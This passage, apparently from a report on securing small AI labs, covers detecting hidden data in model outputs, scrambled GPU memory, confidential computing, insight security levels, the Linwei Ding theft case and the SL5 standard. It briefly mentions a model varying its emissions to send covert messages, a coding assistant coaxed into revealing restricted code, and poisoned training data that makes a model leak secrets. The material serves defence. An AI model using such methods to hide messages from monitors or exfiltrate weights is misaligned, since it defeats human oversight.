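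Checking only a sample of answers keeps the computing bill down. If 1% of answers carried hidden data, a lab would need to check about 100,000 to find 1,000 bad ones. That is 0.7% of the roughly 15 million answers the small lab sends each day, at an average of 2 kilobytes an answer. False alarms are a bigger concern for a small team. Rinberg and colleagues give the false alarm rate as below 1% in their abstract but as 0.01% in their summary of results. If the 100,000 answers contain 500 tokens each, a rate of 0.01% produces 5,000 false alarms and a rate of 1% produces 500,000. Software would have to group the alarms by customer or machine before anyone reviewed them, and Rinberg and colleagues leave that design to each company.

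### Copying weights from chip memory

An attacker in a rented data centre may be able to bypass the lab's limit on outbound data. While a model is running, its weights sit in the memory of graphics chips (GPUs). The attacker could read that memory through a neighbouring machine, or tap the cable between the GPU and its host computer, without using the lab's outbound connection.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes software that makes such a copy harder to use. Standard programs load the weights in order, in large unbroken blocks, so an attacker can work out which numbers belong to which part of the model. CloakLM loads the parts in a random order and scatters them across the chip's memory. It also fills spare capacity on the cable with meaningless traffic. The lab's own software keeps a map of where everything is, so the model's answers don't change.

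In tests on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and two Qwen 3 models with 14 billion and 30 billion, the models ran no slower once loaded. Loading them took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. In the Llama model, the share of memory in unbroken blocks fell from 91% to 2%.

The researchers then attacked their own system. In about eight hours, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model from copied memory without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes with it. CloakLM also slowed copying 48 gigabytes over the cable from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which would still be fast enough for most thieves. For the cable-tapping attack, they simulated the equipment in software and tested only a small image classifier. The stolen copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to 50%, no better than chance.

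These results show that CloakLM defeats attacks designed for an orderly memory layout. The memory attack tried different orderings until the model worked, and a thief who knew about CloakLM might find a better method. Jain and colleagues aim only to make theft harder. They assume that the host computer is secure, so CloakLM would not help against an intruder who reached that computer through an engineer's laptop.

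### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or a network, but the machine has to decrypt them to run the model. With confidential computing, the processor and GPU form a sealed area that the cloud company's management software can't read. Before sending the decryption key, the lab can check a report, signed by the hardware, of the software running there.

On recent Nvidia chips, the hardware encrypts data on the cable between the processor and GPU, and on the links between GPUs in the same protected group. This encryption protects against cable taps, and against other customers and cloud staff who have only software access. It is particularly useful to a small lab, which has little power to inspect its cloud provider.

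Jain and colleagues describe several weaknesses in the systems available in 2025 and 2026:

- The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. The hardware controls which programs can read them, but an attacker with physical access to the chip might get around those controls.
- The largest protected group is a single rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin machines. Data that travels between racks loses the protection, as does any system that includes one machine without the feature.
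- Confidential computing adds roughly 10–20% to response times, and most companies still run their models without it.

Confidential computing also can't distinguish a legitimate user from an intruder who has taken over the lab's approved software. That software has to read the weights to do its job, so the lab still needs an egress limit. The leaders Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth among AI security priorities and a tamper-proof hardware module built for weights eighth. A small lab would have to wait for a chip maker to produce such a module.

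### Could five to ten engineers run this?

None of the three studies estimates how many people its defences need. The staffing figures below are rough judgements for a lab that rents its computing power and already has someone monitoring its network at night.

| Measure | Work to set up | Staff to keep it running | Within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the research cluster | Two people for three months, mostly tracing legitimate traffic | Half a person, mostly handling exceptions | Yes |
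| Gateway and cap for customers' answers | Two people for three months | Half a person | Yes, if the model sends only text |
| Forensic watermark | One person for a month | Almost none | Yes |
| Checking answers with a trusted copy | Three people for six months | One or two people | Only for a team near ten |
| Scrambled chip memory | One person for two months | A quarter of a person, more when the serving software changes | Yes, but only as an experiment |
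| Confidential computing | Two people for three months, with the provider's help | Half a person | Yes for serving on one rack, no for large training runs |

Running everything would take about three or four people, which is most of a team of five and more than a third of a team of ten. The security team doesn't have to do all of it, because the engineers who run the model for customers already know what normal traffic looks like and how the serving software uses memory. Those engineers would also benefit from answer checking, which catches faults that make a model give wrong answers. CloakLM is about 300 lines of code, and Rinberg and colleagues have published their code, but a lab would still have to adapt both to its own systems and maintain them.

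A team of five should start by limiting outbound data from the research cluster, where the cap can be lowest because the cluster serves no customers, and then set up the gateway. Confidential computing is worth adding early if the cloud provider offers it on the machines the lab already rents, since the provider does most of the work. Answer checking can wait until the gateway is in place, because an attacker who can send out a plain copy of the weights has no reason to hide them in the model's answers.

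## Protecting code and research ideas

A strict cap on outbound data can make a terabyte of weights take years to steal, but it barely slows the theft of an idea. A page of notes holds about 2 kilobytes of text, or 16,000 bits. At 2,500 bits per second, roughly the trickle that RAND's SL3 allows for a terabyte of weights, the uncompressed weights would take about a century to copy out, but the whole page gets out in seconds:

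16,000 bits ÷ 2,500 bits per second = 6.4 seconds

A person can memorise a page of research ideas, so a thief may not need the network to steal them. Research code is larger but still small. Thieves took private code from Mistral in May 2026.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who adapted RAND's levels to this problem, define algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve AI systems. The term covers ideas and the code that implements them, but not weights, raw training data or anything already public.

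One of their examples is the 2022 "Chinchilla" finding about how to divide computing power between model size and the amount of training text. Developers had been building models that were too large for the amount of text they trained them on. With the same computing power, a smaller model trained on more text does better. Establishing this took a series of experiments, but a researcher could pass it on in one sentence, and a rival could use it in the next training run. The Chinchilla team published the result. A lab that wanted to keep such a finding secret would have to guard every document, screen and conversation in which it came up.

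Some ideas are easier to protect than others. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal than a prompting trick. An idea that three people need is safer than one that every engineer uses, and outsiders can work out some ideas by studying the finished product. Unfortunately, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to defend.

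Ideas also go out of date. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. A secret that halves the computing power a lab needs for training is therefore worth about eight months of the field's normal progress. A trick that rivals are likely to find next month isn't worth much protection.

### Twenty experts and 44 ways to steal an idea

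The study drew on 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely in their own time. The team also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts and searched the literature for real cases.

Before the workshop, the experts filled in worksheets on which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and which defences would work. The team converted their yes-or-no answers into scores from 1 to 5, compared the attackers' scores with the defenders', and adjusted the security levels where the two differed widely. It then asked for comments from participants and people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers.

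A high score therefore means that most experts thought an attack was possible, not that it would usually succeed. The published tables don't include the scores, so readers can't see how close the votes were. The panel was also weighted heavily towards security. It included four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human intelligence. It had only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety, so the people who would have to work under the restrictions had little say in them.

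| Category | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Using a flaw the lab hasn't patched |
| Misusing credentials | 3 | Finding an access key in old code |
| Breaking access controls | 2 | Forging a login |
| Going around access controls | 2 | Copying a forgotten backup |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Getting a coding assistant to reveal restricted code |
| Human intelligence | 7 | Drawing a researcher out over dinner |
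| Surveillance and network access | 9 | Filming a whiteboard through a window |
| Physical access | 9 | Reading a laptop screen on a train |
| Suppliers | 4 | Breaking into the company that runs the lab's chat service |

Thirty-eight of the 44 attacks come from RAND's 2024 list of attacks on model weights. One of the six new attacks is poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets. The other five are spying from outside a building, bugging it from inside, looking over someone's shoulder, coaxing secrets out of staff in conversation, and learning them from former employees. These five would not work for stealing a terabyte of data, but they work well for stealing an idea that fits in a sentence. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers who looked at screens and desks got sensitive information in 91% of attempts.

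### Conversations, conferences and careless sharing

The experts rated getting information through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from OC1 amateurs to OC5 state operations. Many of these leaks come from careless talk at conferences or among friends.

A deliberate attacker can exploit the same habits. At a conference dinner, someone might claim that a certain training method never works on large models. A researcher who knows otherwise may correct them and, after a few friendly questions, explain how to make it work. Researchers are used to open discussion and may not know which details their employer considers secret. An amateur with $1,000 can afford to attend some of these events, but someone who doesn't understand the field would struggle to ask the right questions.

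Former employees are a harder problem. A lab can take back a researcher's laptop and close their account, but the researcher still remembers what worked. Some who move to another lab won't realise that a habit they picked up at the old one is one of its secrets.

### ISL1 to ISL3

The insight security levels build on the levels for weights, so a lab at ISL1 has also done everything in SL1. A lab can choose different targets for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its ideas if it thinks attackers mostly want the weights.

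ISL1 adds only five measures:

- Test versions of models stay off the public internet.
- Office software blocks macros, which are small programs inside documents.
- Security software watches laptops and servers for malicious behaviour.
- Other tools watch the network for intruders.
- Staff sign non-disclosure agreements that explicitly cover research ideas.

At ISL2, the lab closes gaps that opportunistic attackers commonly use.

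| ISL2 measure | What it hinders |
|---|---|
| Encrypted disks on every device that holds research | Reading a lost laptop |
| Encrypted company channels, with no personal email or texts for sensitive work | Interception and stray copies |
| Access by role, and a login for every cloud service and API | Browsing by people with no need |
| Shredding paper and wiping old devices | Searching discarded equipment |
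| Approved browser extensions only | An extension that reads whatever a researcher opens |
| Central management of phones and laptops | Unpatched or lost devices |
| No access keys inside apps or web pages | Anyone who inspects the app's code |
| Review before sensitive ideas go into training data | A model that repeats secrets to customers |
| Less detail in public interfaces and error messages | Working out a model's design from outside |
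| Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it | One hacked account that exposes every project |
| Internet address filtering | Contact with known attack sites |
| Formal exit procedures | Leavers who keep files or access |
| Security training | Careless talk and manipulation |
| Protection for staff who report concerns | Silence about a colleague's behaviour |

Most of this costs little. The hardest change for a small lab is probably sharing less, since many research groups let everyone read everything.

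ISL3 is the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, and researchers will notice it every day.

| ISL3 measure | What it hinders |
|---|---|
| Access that depends on role, project, location and device | A stolen login used elsewhere |
| Administrator rights for one task at a time | Misuse of powerful accounts |
| Centrally controlled encryption with revocable keys | Stolen devices |
| Company devices only, no USB drives, unused ports off, restricted email on phones | Copying to personal equipment |
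| Isolated browsers, with limits on copying, printing and screenshots | Pasting secrets into outside accounts |
| Separate network zones and close inspection of sensitive devices | Intruders who spread, hidden hardware |
| Sensitivity labels, watermarks, clear desks and screened windows | Stray papers, visitors and cameras |
| File labels that the operating system enforces | Saving a file somewhere unapproved |
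| Secure deletion, protected memory, and sensitive parts combined only when a job runs | Leftover copies |
| Compartments with codewords, member lists, training and their own non-disclosure agreements | One person or account that reaches everything |
| Monitoring of transfers between compartments | Slow collection across projects |
| Critical keys split among several holders | One rogue key-holder |
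| Checked and frozen versions of outside code, with unknown code opened on a separate system | Poisoned packages |
| Safer programming languages and software that blocks attacks as it runs | Flaws in critical systems |
| Data-loss-prevention software, which looks for sensitive files leaving the company | Uploads to personal accounts |
| Background screening and random spot checks | Risky hires, ignored rules |
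| Software that learns each person's normal behaviour | An insider who starts collecting other teams' files |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't rank the measures within a level. Company-only devices, data-loss prevention and a few compartments are sensible places to start for a lab that can't afford all of ISL3, because they limit ordinary staff mistakes as well as theft. File labels can come later, since somebody has to decide how sensitive each document is and keep the labels up to date.

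### ISL4 and ISL5

ISL4, which is meant to stop standard operations by states, restricts employees' lives as well as their computers. The most sensitive work runs on networks with no internet connection, in shielded and soundproofed rooms without Wi-Fi or personal phones. Two people must be present to open the most valuable material. Each copy carries a hidden mark, and some contain small deliberate errors, so the lab can trace a leak. Staff need approval to travel abroad, report relationships that might expose them to pressure, and submit papers and blog posts for review. They can't use coding assistants hosted by other companies, although an AI lab could run its own.

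At ISL5, nobody works remotely, and people in the most secret projects belong to only one compartment. They may need government clearance, and some may have to live on site. Each compartment buys its equipment through separate suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think labs would need years of preparation, and might need government help, to reach ISL4 or ISL5.

### The Linwei Ding case

Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents from the company's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The documents were plans for research infrastructure, not model weights, and described Google's custom AI chips, its GPU-based systems, a special network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips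 into a supercomputer.

Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023, while still working for Google, he was setting up his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's designs. In December 2023 he downloaded the documents to his own computer, and less than two weeks later he resigned.

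That was about 19 months after the first upload, and the theft seems to have gone unnoticed for most or all of that time. Ding had a genuine login, so stronger passwords or security keys would not have helped. Google's controls on outgoing files failed. Google either allowed uploads to personal storage accounts or didn't act on them in time, and traffic to its own cloud probably looked like normal work. A limit on upload speed would not have caught him either. At 2 kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages of plain text would take less than four hours to send at 2,500 bits per second.

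Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024. His lawyer argued at trial that the documents weren't legally trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's employee rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

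In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions, but the theft convictions stood. He found too little evidence that Ding had intended to benefit the Chinese government or known that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In his ruling, he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

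Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

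A small lab can't count on the courts to deter theft, since this case took two and a half years and ended in a short sentence. It should also worry that the thief, with a "feeble" effort, took so much from a company with far more security staff than any small lab has.

### Splitting up a training recipe

Compartmentalisation means dividing secret work into parts and giving each person only the parts they need. It can't stop someone like Ding from leaking what he works on, but it limits how much else he can take.

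Suppose a 300-person lab has a recipe that makes its models much cheaper to train. The recipe covers the choice of data, the settings for the main training run, and the methods for improving the model afterwards. The numbers below are assumptions.

| Group | People | Access before | Access after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research leads | 6 | Full recipe | Full recipe |
| Data team | 20 | Full recipe | Data choices |
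| Main training team | 24 | Full recipe | Training settings |
| Post-training team | 30 | Full recipe | Post-training methods |
| Infrastructure engineers | 30 | Full recipe | Can run jobs without reading the recipe |
| Product engineers | 40 | Full recipe | None |
| Other staff | 150 | None | None |

The number of people who can read the full recipe falls from 150 to 6. If each of them independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the lab's yearly risk of losing the whole recipe this way changes as follows:

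Before: 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰ = 14%

After: 1 − 0.999⁶ = 0.6%

The chance that at least part of it leaks falls much less, to about 8%, because 80 people still each hold a part. Some parts may be valuable on their own, and several insiders could combine their parts.

Compartments reduce collaboration. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a researcher on a data team, Dr. Chen, who wants to know how a recipe's efficiency depends on the training data. With no compartments, she asks a colleague, who pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, she goes through her manager and gets a summary. At ISL3, someone inside the recipe's compartment writes a version that leaves out the techniques, and the system logs the transfer.

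Dr. Chen gets an answer to her question, but she can no longer notice things nobody thought to ask about. For example, the training team might spend a week on a fault that keeps interrupting its runs, while a data specialist who saw the logs might recognise at once that the same documents keep appearing twice. The 300-person lab would lose many chance discoveries like this, and new staff would take longer to learn how the whole system works.

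A coding assistant that can read the lab's entire codebase may also undo the separation by suggesting restricted code to someone who isn't allowed to open it. Each compartment therefore needs its own assistant, or one that can read only what its user can.

### Fewer people with wider access

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give no separate advice for small labs, but size changes the insider risk in two opposite ways.

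A small lab has fewer people to vet, and managers know them better. In a company of 300, colleagues have a fair chance of noticing that an engineer is also running a start-up abroad. A company as large as Google has to rely more on software and formal reports. But familiarity can also weaken security, because people are slower to report a friend and more likely to send one a file without asking why.

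Each person in a small lab also tends to know more. The same researcher might choose the data, start the training run and test the finished model. In the example above, 150 people could read the recipe before the lab split it up. A company of 3,000 that gave 5% of its staff access would have the same number of readers. The small lab has fewer possible leakers only if it restricts access too. Even then, one of its six research leads could leave for a competitor knowing the whole recipe.

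Administrators are the weakest point. A typical 300-person software firm has about three IT staff, and at a lab, they might be able to give themselves access to any compartment and then delete the record of doing so. A large company can have a separate team review its administrators' actions, but at a small lab, administrators may be reviewed by their only close colleague or may review themselves. Software that looks for unusual behaviour is less useful here because administrators routinely access everything.

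A small lab can reduce this risk without hiring a second team. It can send its logs to an outside monitoring company that its own administrators can't overrule, and require a research lead to approve every change to a compartment's member list. It can also adopt an ISL4 measure and require administrators to take holidays while somebody else does their job. The stand-in may find hidden accounts or odd permissions, but this only works if the lab has a second person who understands the systems.

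### What secrecy costs

The experts agreed on using compartments, on the importance of insider threats and on most of ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed about physical security. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states. A small lab that isn't trying to stop states can settle this question later.

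Measures that slow research were more controversial. Experts on both sides mostly agreed that security was needed and that strict measures would disrupt research, but they disagreed about whether the ideas were valuable enough to justify the disruption. That depends on the lab, and a panel with one AI researcher is poorly placed to settle it.

Secrecy can also slow safety research outside the lab, because others can't test, correct or reuse a method they haven't seen. Other developers could adopt reinforcement learning from human feedback, and critics could look for its faults, because its inventors published it.

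Scrutiny inside the lab can also suffer if a safety team sees only summaries written by the training team, because the training team then chooses what its reviewers see. ISL2's whistleblower protection covers security concerns, so a lab would need to extend it to staff who think a model is dangerous.

But publication also helps careless developers and criminals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that methods for improving a finished model are often cheap, so a small group could use them to make a freely available model more dangerous. They take no position on which ideas labs should share and call the question highly contested.

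The objection is a strong one to keeping everything secret, but a much weaker one to guarding a few valuable recipes. A small lab could publish its safety findings without the settings that make its training cheap. It could also give full access to two of its own safety researchers and two outside evaluators. In the example above, that would raise the number of people who know the recipe from 6 to 10, and the yearly risk of a full leak from 0.6% to 1%.

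## The SL5 standard and what a small lab cannot do alone

Output caps and compartments make theft harder for criminals and disloyal staff, but they would not reliably stop a leading power that had made a lab one of its top priorities. RAND calls protection against that kind of attack SL5, and its 2024 report listed measures a lab would need to reach it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (March 2026) is the first version of a formal standard for reaching that level.

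The SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, produced the standard. Lisa Thiergart, whose estimates of labs' security levels appear above, leads it with Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive. According to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, about 50 people take part, including decision-makers at AI labs, chip providers, data-centre operators and national security leaders. The task force wants US labs to have the option of putting SL5 in place within three to six months of deciding they need it.

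### How the standard works

The SL5 standard is what security specialists call an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many of the catalogue's entries have blanks for each organisation to fill in. The SL5 standard repeats NIST's wording, fills in blanks and adds notes on AI. For example, one NIST entry calls for two interlocking doors at locations the organisation chooses, and the SL5 standard specifies every entrance to and exit from the protected area.

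The first version of the SL5 standard contains 43 controls in ten families, 11 of which mainly concern the AI chips themselves. It covers only the facilities, hardware and workforce measures that a lab has to plan years ahead. A finished data centre, for example, can't be shielded at short notice. The complete standard will build on IL6, which the *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the US defence department's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information. A lab that met all 43 controls would therefore still have a lot of work to do to meet the complete standard.

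The task force is aiming for SL5 in 2028 or 2029. That target depends more on when labs might need SL5 than on how long it takes to build. IST cites predictions that AI could reach human-level general intelligence within one to three years, and expects SL5 to arrive too late by default, after AI has begun to automate AI research. RAND's 2024 estimate of five years also gives 2029.

### What comes between SL3 and SL5

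A lab at SL3 would have to get through SL4 first. The table shows some of the measures that RAND (2024) lists for each.

| Area | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Strict allowlisting, with records of how suppliers built each program | Written by the lab or an extremely reliable supplier |
| Hardware | Weights stay encrypted while the model runs | Mathematical proof that key components work as designed; noise and delays to disguise signals |
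| Staff | Occasional tests of employees' integrity | Supervision for everyone with physical access; personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material |
| Testing | The lab repeatedly tries to steal its own weights | The lab also searches crucial software for unknown flaws |
| Company policy | Vetting of investors; leak prevention comes before other goals | Security comes before keeping the service running |
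| Government equivalent | The strictest US standard for unclassified cloud services | Protection for top-secret intelligence |

Under the last SL5 policy, engineers can't plug an outside device into the isolated network to diagnose a fault, even one that has taken down the lab's product for customers.

Most small labs cannot afford SL4. Its security team of about 100 people would cost $20 million a year at $200,000 each, before buildings and equipment. A company with enough money could still reach SL4 on its own. Thiergart said in 2025 that SL5, unlike the levels below it, would require industry and government to work together.

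### Six controls that few companies have

The SL5 standard doesn't give a timetable for each control. The lead times here are rough judgements for an organisation that starts now.

| Control | Attack it answers | Lead time | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded buildings without windows | Picking up computers' signals or staff conversations from outside | 2–4 years | Data-centre operator |
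| Isolated networks with a hardware cap on output | Copying the weights out, even if nobody notices | 1–3 years | Data-centre operator and lab |
| Chips that don't trust the computer they sit in | Reading the weights through a hacked server | 3 years or more | Chip maker |
| Five tiers of staff vetting | Spies, bribery and blackmail | 1–2 years | Lab, with government records |
| Inspected hardware from known suppliers | Equipment altered before delivery | 1–3 years | Chip maker and data-centre operator |
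| Screening of all incoming data | Poisoned training data and hidden instructions | Unknown | Lab and outside researchers |

Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals that can reveal what they are processing. The standard puts everything connected to the weights inside "Red Zones", which have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, filtered power and no wireless devices. The racks that process the weights need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. This shielding also guards against the risk that an advanced model deliberately varies its computer's emissions to send messages.

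Inside the Red Zones, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", which have no internet connection and only a narrow link to the rest of the lab's protected network. Hardware caps the outbound flow so tightly that a theft would take too long even if nobody ever detected it. The standard leaves the exact rate open. Suppose a lab wants a theft to take ten years, and a thief can shrink a terabyte of weights sixteenfold, to 500 billion bits:

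500,000,000,000 bits ÷ 315,000,000 seconds = about 1,600 bits per second

That is roughly one page of text every ten seconds for everyone who works with the model. A lab with a model ten times larger could allow ten times as much, so the rule is hardest on labs with small models. Another rule is easier for a small lab to meet. It confines each enclave to a single site and forbids direct network links between enclaves. Large companies that spread a training run over several sites would have to rethink how they train, while a lab that uses one cluster might not have to change anything.

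No part of the SL5 network is open to the public, so a lab couldn't sell access to its best model from there. Thiergart listed as an open question whether labs could run models at SL5 at all after training. A small lab that depends on API sales would have to sell access to weaker models on ordinary servers.

In an ordinary server, the host computer controls the AI chip and can usually read its memory. The standard calls for chips that shut the host out before they decrypt anything, run only signed code, and can prove their identity remotely. Chip makers have to design these features in before manufacture. A lab of 300 people buys or rents too few chips to influence the design, so it will get whatever larger customers ask for. The task force isn't sure that suitable chips will be available in time.

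Vetting sounds like something a lab could do alone. Each job gets one of five sensitivity levels, and people at the top level fill in a form modelled on the one for US security clearances, give interviews and go through screening again every 13 months. Only they can enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people have to be present at all times. If the zone is staffed day and night, that takes:

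2 people × 168 hours ÷ 40 hours = 8.4 full-time employees

This is more than the whole security team of a typical 300-person software firm. The bigger problem is that a private company can't search a government's intelligence files, and the SL5 standard acknowledges that private vetting may be too weak without government help. Thiergart considers US clearances too slow for the industry, which also depends heavily on foreign engineers. It is also unclear how to screen those engineers to an equivalent standard. A French lab such as Mistral would need help from its own government.

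The standard's hardware controls include X-rays and electrical tests of critical parts, checks on suppliers several steps up the supply chain, and two encryption devices from different makers on every link between sites. A lab that rents its machines can do almost none of this. Even a lab that buys them may not have access to the US Trusted Foundry programme, which vets chip factories, unless it works for the government.

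Data screening is the least mature of the six, and no supplier can yet sell a lab a solution. RAND's levels mostly leave out sabotage, but the SL5 standard addresses it by keeping all outside data in a physically separate area until it passes checks. A lab can restrict outbound data to very small amounts, but training a model means bringing in enormous amounts of text, images and code, any of which an attacker could have poisoned. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the best available detection methods aren't good enough against sophisticated attackers.

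### Why money alone would not get a lab there quickly

Some of the equipment doesn't exist. RAND wanted secure hardware modules that could hold the weights and run the model without ever releasing the weights, but thought developing these modules would take more research.

Replacing software may take even longer. Researchers at a typical lab rely on many outside packages, and SL5 rules most of them out. The lab could write its own replacements, but flaws tend to last longer in software with few users because fewer people run into them. An attacker with only a small chance of planting malicious code in a popular package might have a good chance of finding an accidental flaw in the lab's version. The lab would also have to hire more engineers, any of whom could be an insider threat. AI tools that find and fix flaws should help, though attackers have them too.

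People also take time to change how they work. Researchers would have to wait for approval to run some experiments and could no longer export large amounts of data from others. Safety research could suffer more than most work, because much of it involves testing how the most capable model behaves. A lab of 100 people can probably change its habits faster than a lab of 5,000, but it can't rewrite its software faster.

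### A national programme

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has published a proposal for the US government to take on much of this work. The essay comes from the RAND project that defined the security levels. Under the proposal, the White House would lead a two-to-three-year "sprint". The National Security Agency would help audit labs' software, the defence research agency DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure programs and prove them correct, and other agencies would trace hardware supply chains and design faster screening for staff. Government hackers would attack important AI systems every quarter, using methods that commercial testers can't use.

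After a feasibility study, the defence or energy department would set up small pilot sites that could run models but not train them from scratch. Full-scale sites would follow. The government would own them and a public-private partnership would operate them, much like the US national laboratories.

A pilot site could be very useful to a small lab that finds out after training that its model is dangerous. IFP suggests using the sites as emergency shelter for such models. The lab could move the weights there within weeks instead of waiting years for its own building. It would still have to protect the weights during training and the move, and deal with every copy left behind.

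IFP estimates that the full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. Neither RAND nor the SL5 Task Force gives an estimate. Even $20 billion would be about a hundred times the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra. IFP doesn't say how much of its figure is for security and how much is for a data centre that somebody would have built anyway. Whatever the split, a lab of a few hundred people could not pay for the sites alone.

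Several others want the government to be more involved. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat lab security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues more modestly that the government has intelligence and security expertise that labs could use. An intelligence agency's warning that a particular job applicant is suspicious costs a small lab nothing and may be worth more to it than another security product.

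Government help also carries risks, however. An agency that tests a lab's defences learns how to get past them, and one that owns the lab's building can decide who uses it. A small lab would have little say over either.

### Would renting from a secure provider be enough?

By a rough count, a lab that rents its computing could carry out a dozen of the 43 controls by itself, such as two-person approval, personnel screening and a programme to detect insider threats. The 11 chip controls depend on chip makers, and most of the other 20 depend on whoever owns the building and buys the equipment. For example, the lab can't build a shielded wall around its share of someone else's data centre or X-ray another company's machines.

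A provider could do those things once and spread the cost over many customers. US agencies already rent cloud services for secret data under IL6, so this arrangement can work. But in 2025 IFP wrote that no existing site could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation, so labs had nothing at that level to rent.

If an SL5 provider did exist, renting from it would solve perhaps two-thirds of the problem. The lab would still have to decide which employees could send code into the enclave, and a spy among them would have valid permission. The lab would also have to test and sign every program that accesses the weights, because the standard bans interactive coding in the enclave. And it would need to trust the provider's staff, who would have physical access to the machines.

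Chips that can prove their identity would reduce that last problem, because the lab could check each machine before sending its weights. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE introduced the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that ties weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*), so the standard is still far from ready for a lab to rely on against a state.

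### Should small labs aim this high?

The argument for holding small labs to SL5 is that much of the harm from a security failure falls on others, so a lab left to its own judgement will spend too little. IFP points out that if a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits don't change. Much of the harm from a stolen model doesn't affect those profits either. On this view, nobody should train a model that is worth a state's full effort to attack without matching protection, and a small budget doesn't excuse a lab any more than it would excuse a small company that wanted to run a nuclear reactor.

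The main objection is that only a few giant companies, or governments, could meet such a rule. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the security industry. They warn that very strict requirements could favour rich companies and keep small ones out of the market. They compare four approaches:

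- Mandatory government standards would give the most security and impose the heaviest burden.
- Security conditions for selling AI to the federal government would bind only companies that want the business.
- Industry certification would be lighter, but probably weaker.
- Voluntary cooperation would burden nobody, and would improve security only in places.

Mitch and colleagues also recommend matching requirements to a company's risk and its capacity. That makes sense for audits and paperwork, but less so for the defences themselves, because an intelligence agency won't limit its attack to what a short-staffed lab can handle. Voluntary cooperation looks more promising for small labs than its low overall score suggests, because it could give them government penetration testing, threat intelligence and staff vetting, which they would struggle to buy.

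Critics of a universal SL5 rule also correctly point out that most small labs don't face this threat. Top-priority operations are by definition rare, and a state has little reason to use one on a model that is no better than what anyone can download. Lawmakers have made a similar distinction. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* reports that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring large frontier developers to protect their weights against theft and tampering from January 2027.

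The hard case is a lab of 300 people with one of the best models in the world. The argument for SL5 is much stronger here, because the lab's small size does nothing to reduce the harm from a theft. But a strict rule would currently stop the largest labs too, since none of them has SL5. It would affect small labs differently from large ones only once the first secure sites opened, and the effect would then depend on who could rent space in them. If small labs could, the rule would slow them down and lose them some customers. If two or three of their competitors owned the sites, the rule would probably force small labs to stop developing frontier models.

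Falling short of SL5 is also much better than giving up, because a lab that can stop everyone except the top few intelligence agencies prevents some of the worst outcomes. A state that steals a model has its own reasons to keep it from terrorists and rival states, whereas a criminal group might sell it to anyone.

RAND advises labs that might later need more security to start on the slowest measures from higher levels while still finishing the lower ones. A small lab can do some of this cheaply. It can keep the code that touches the weights short enough to review by hand, choose chips whose identity can be verified when it next signs a contract, and ask its cloud provider now whether it plans to build anything like a Red Zone.

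## The May 2026 package attack on Mistral and OpenAI

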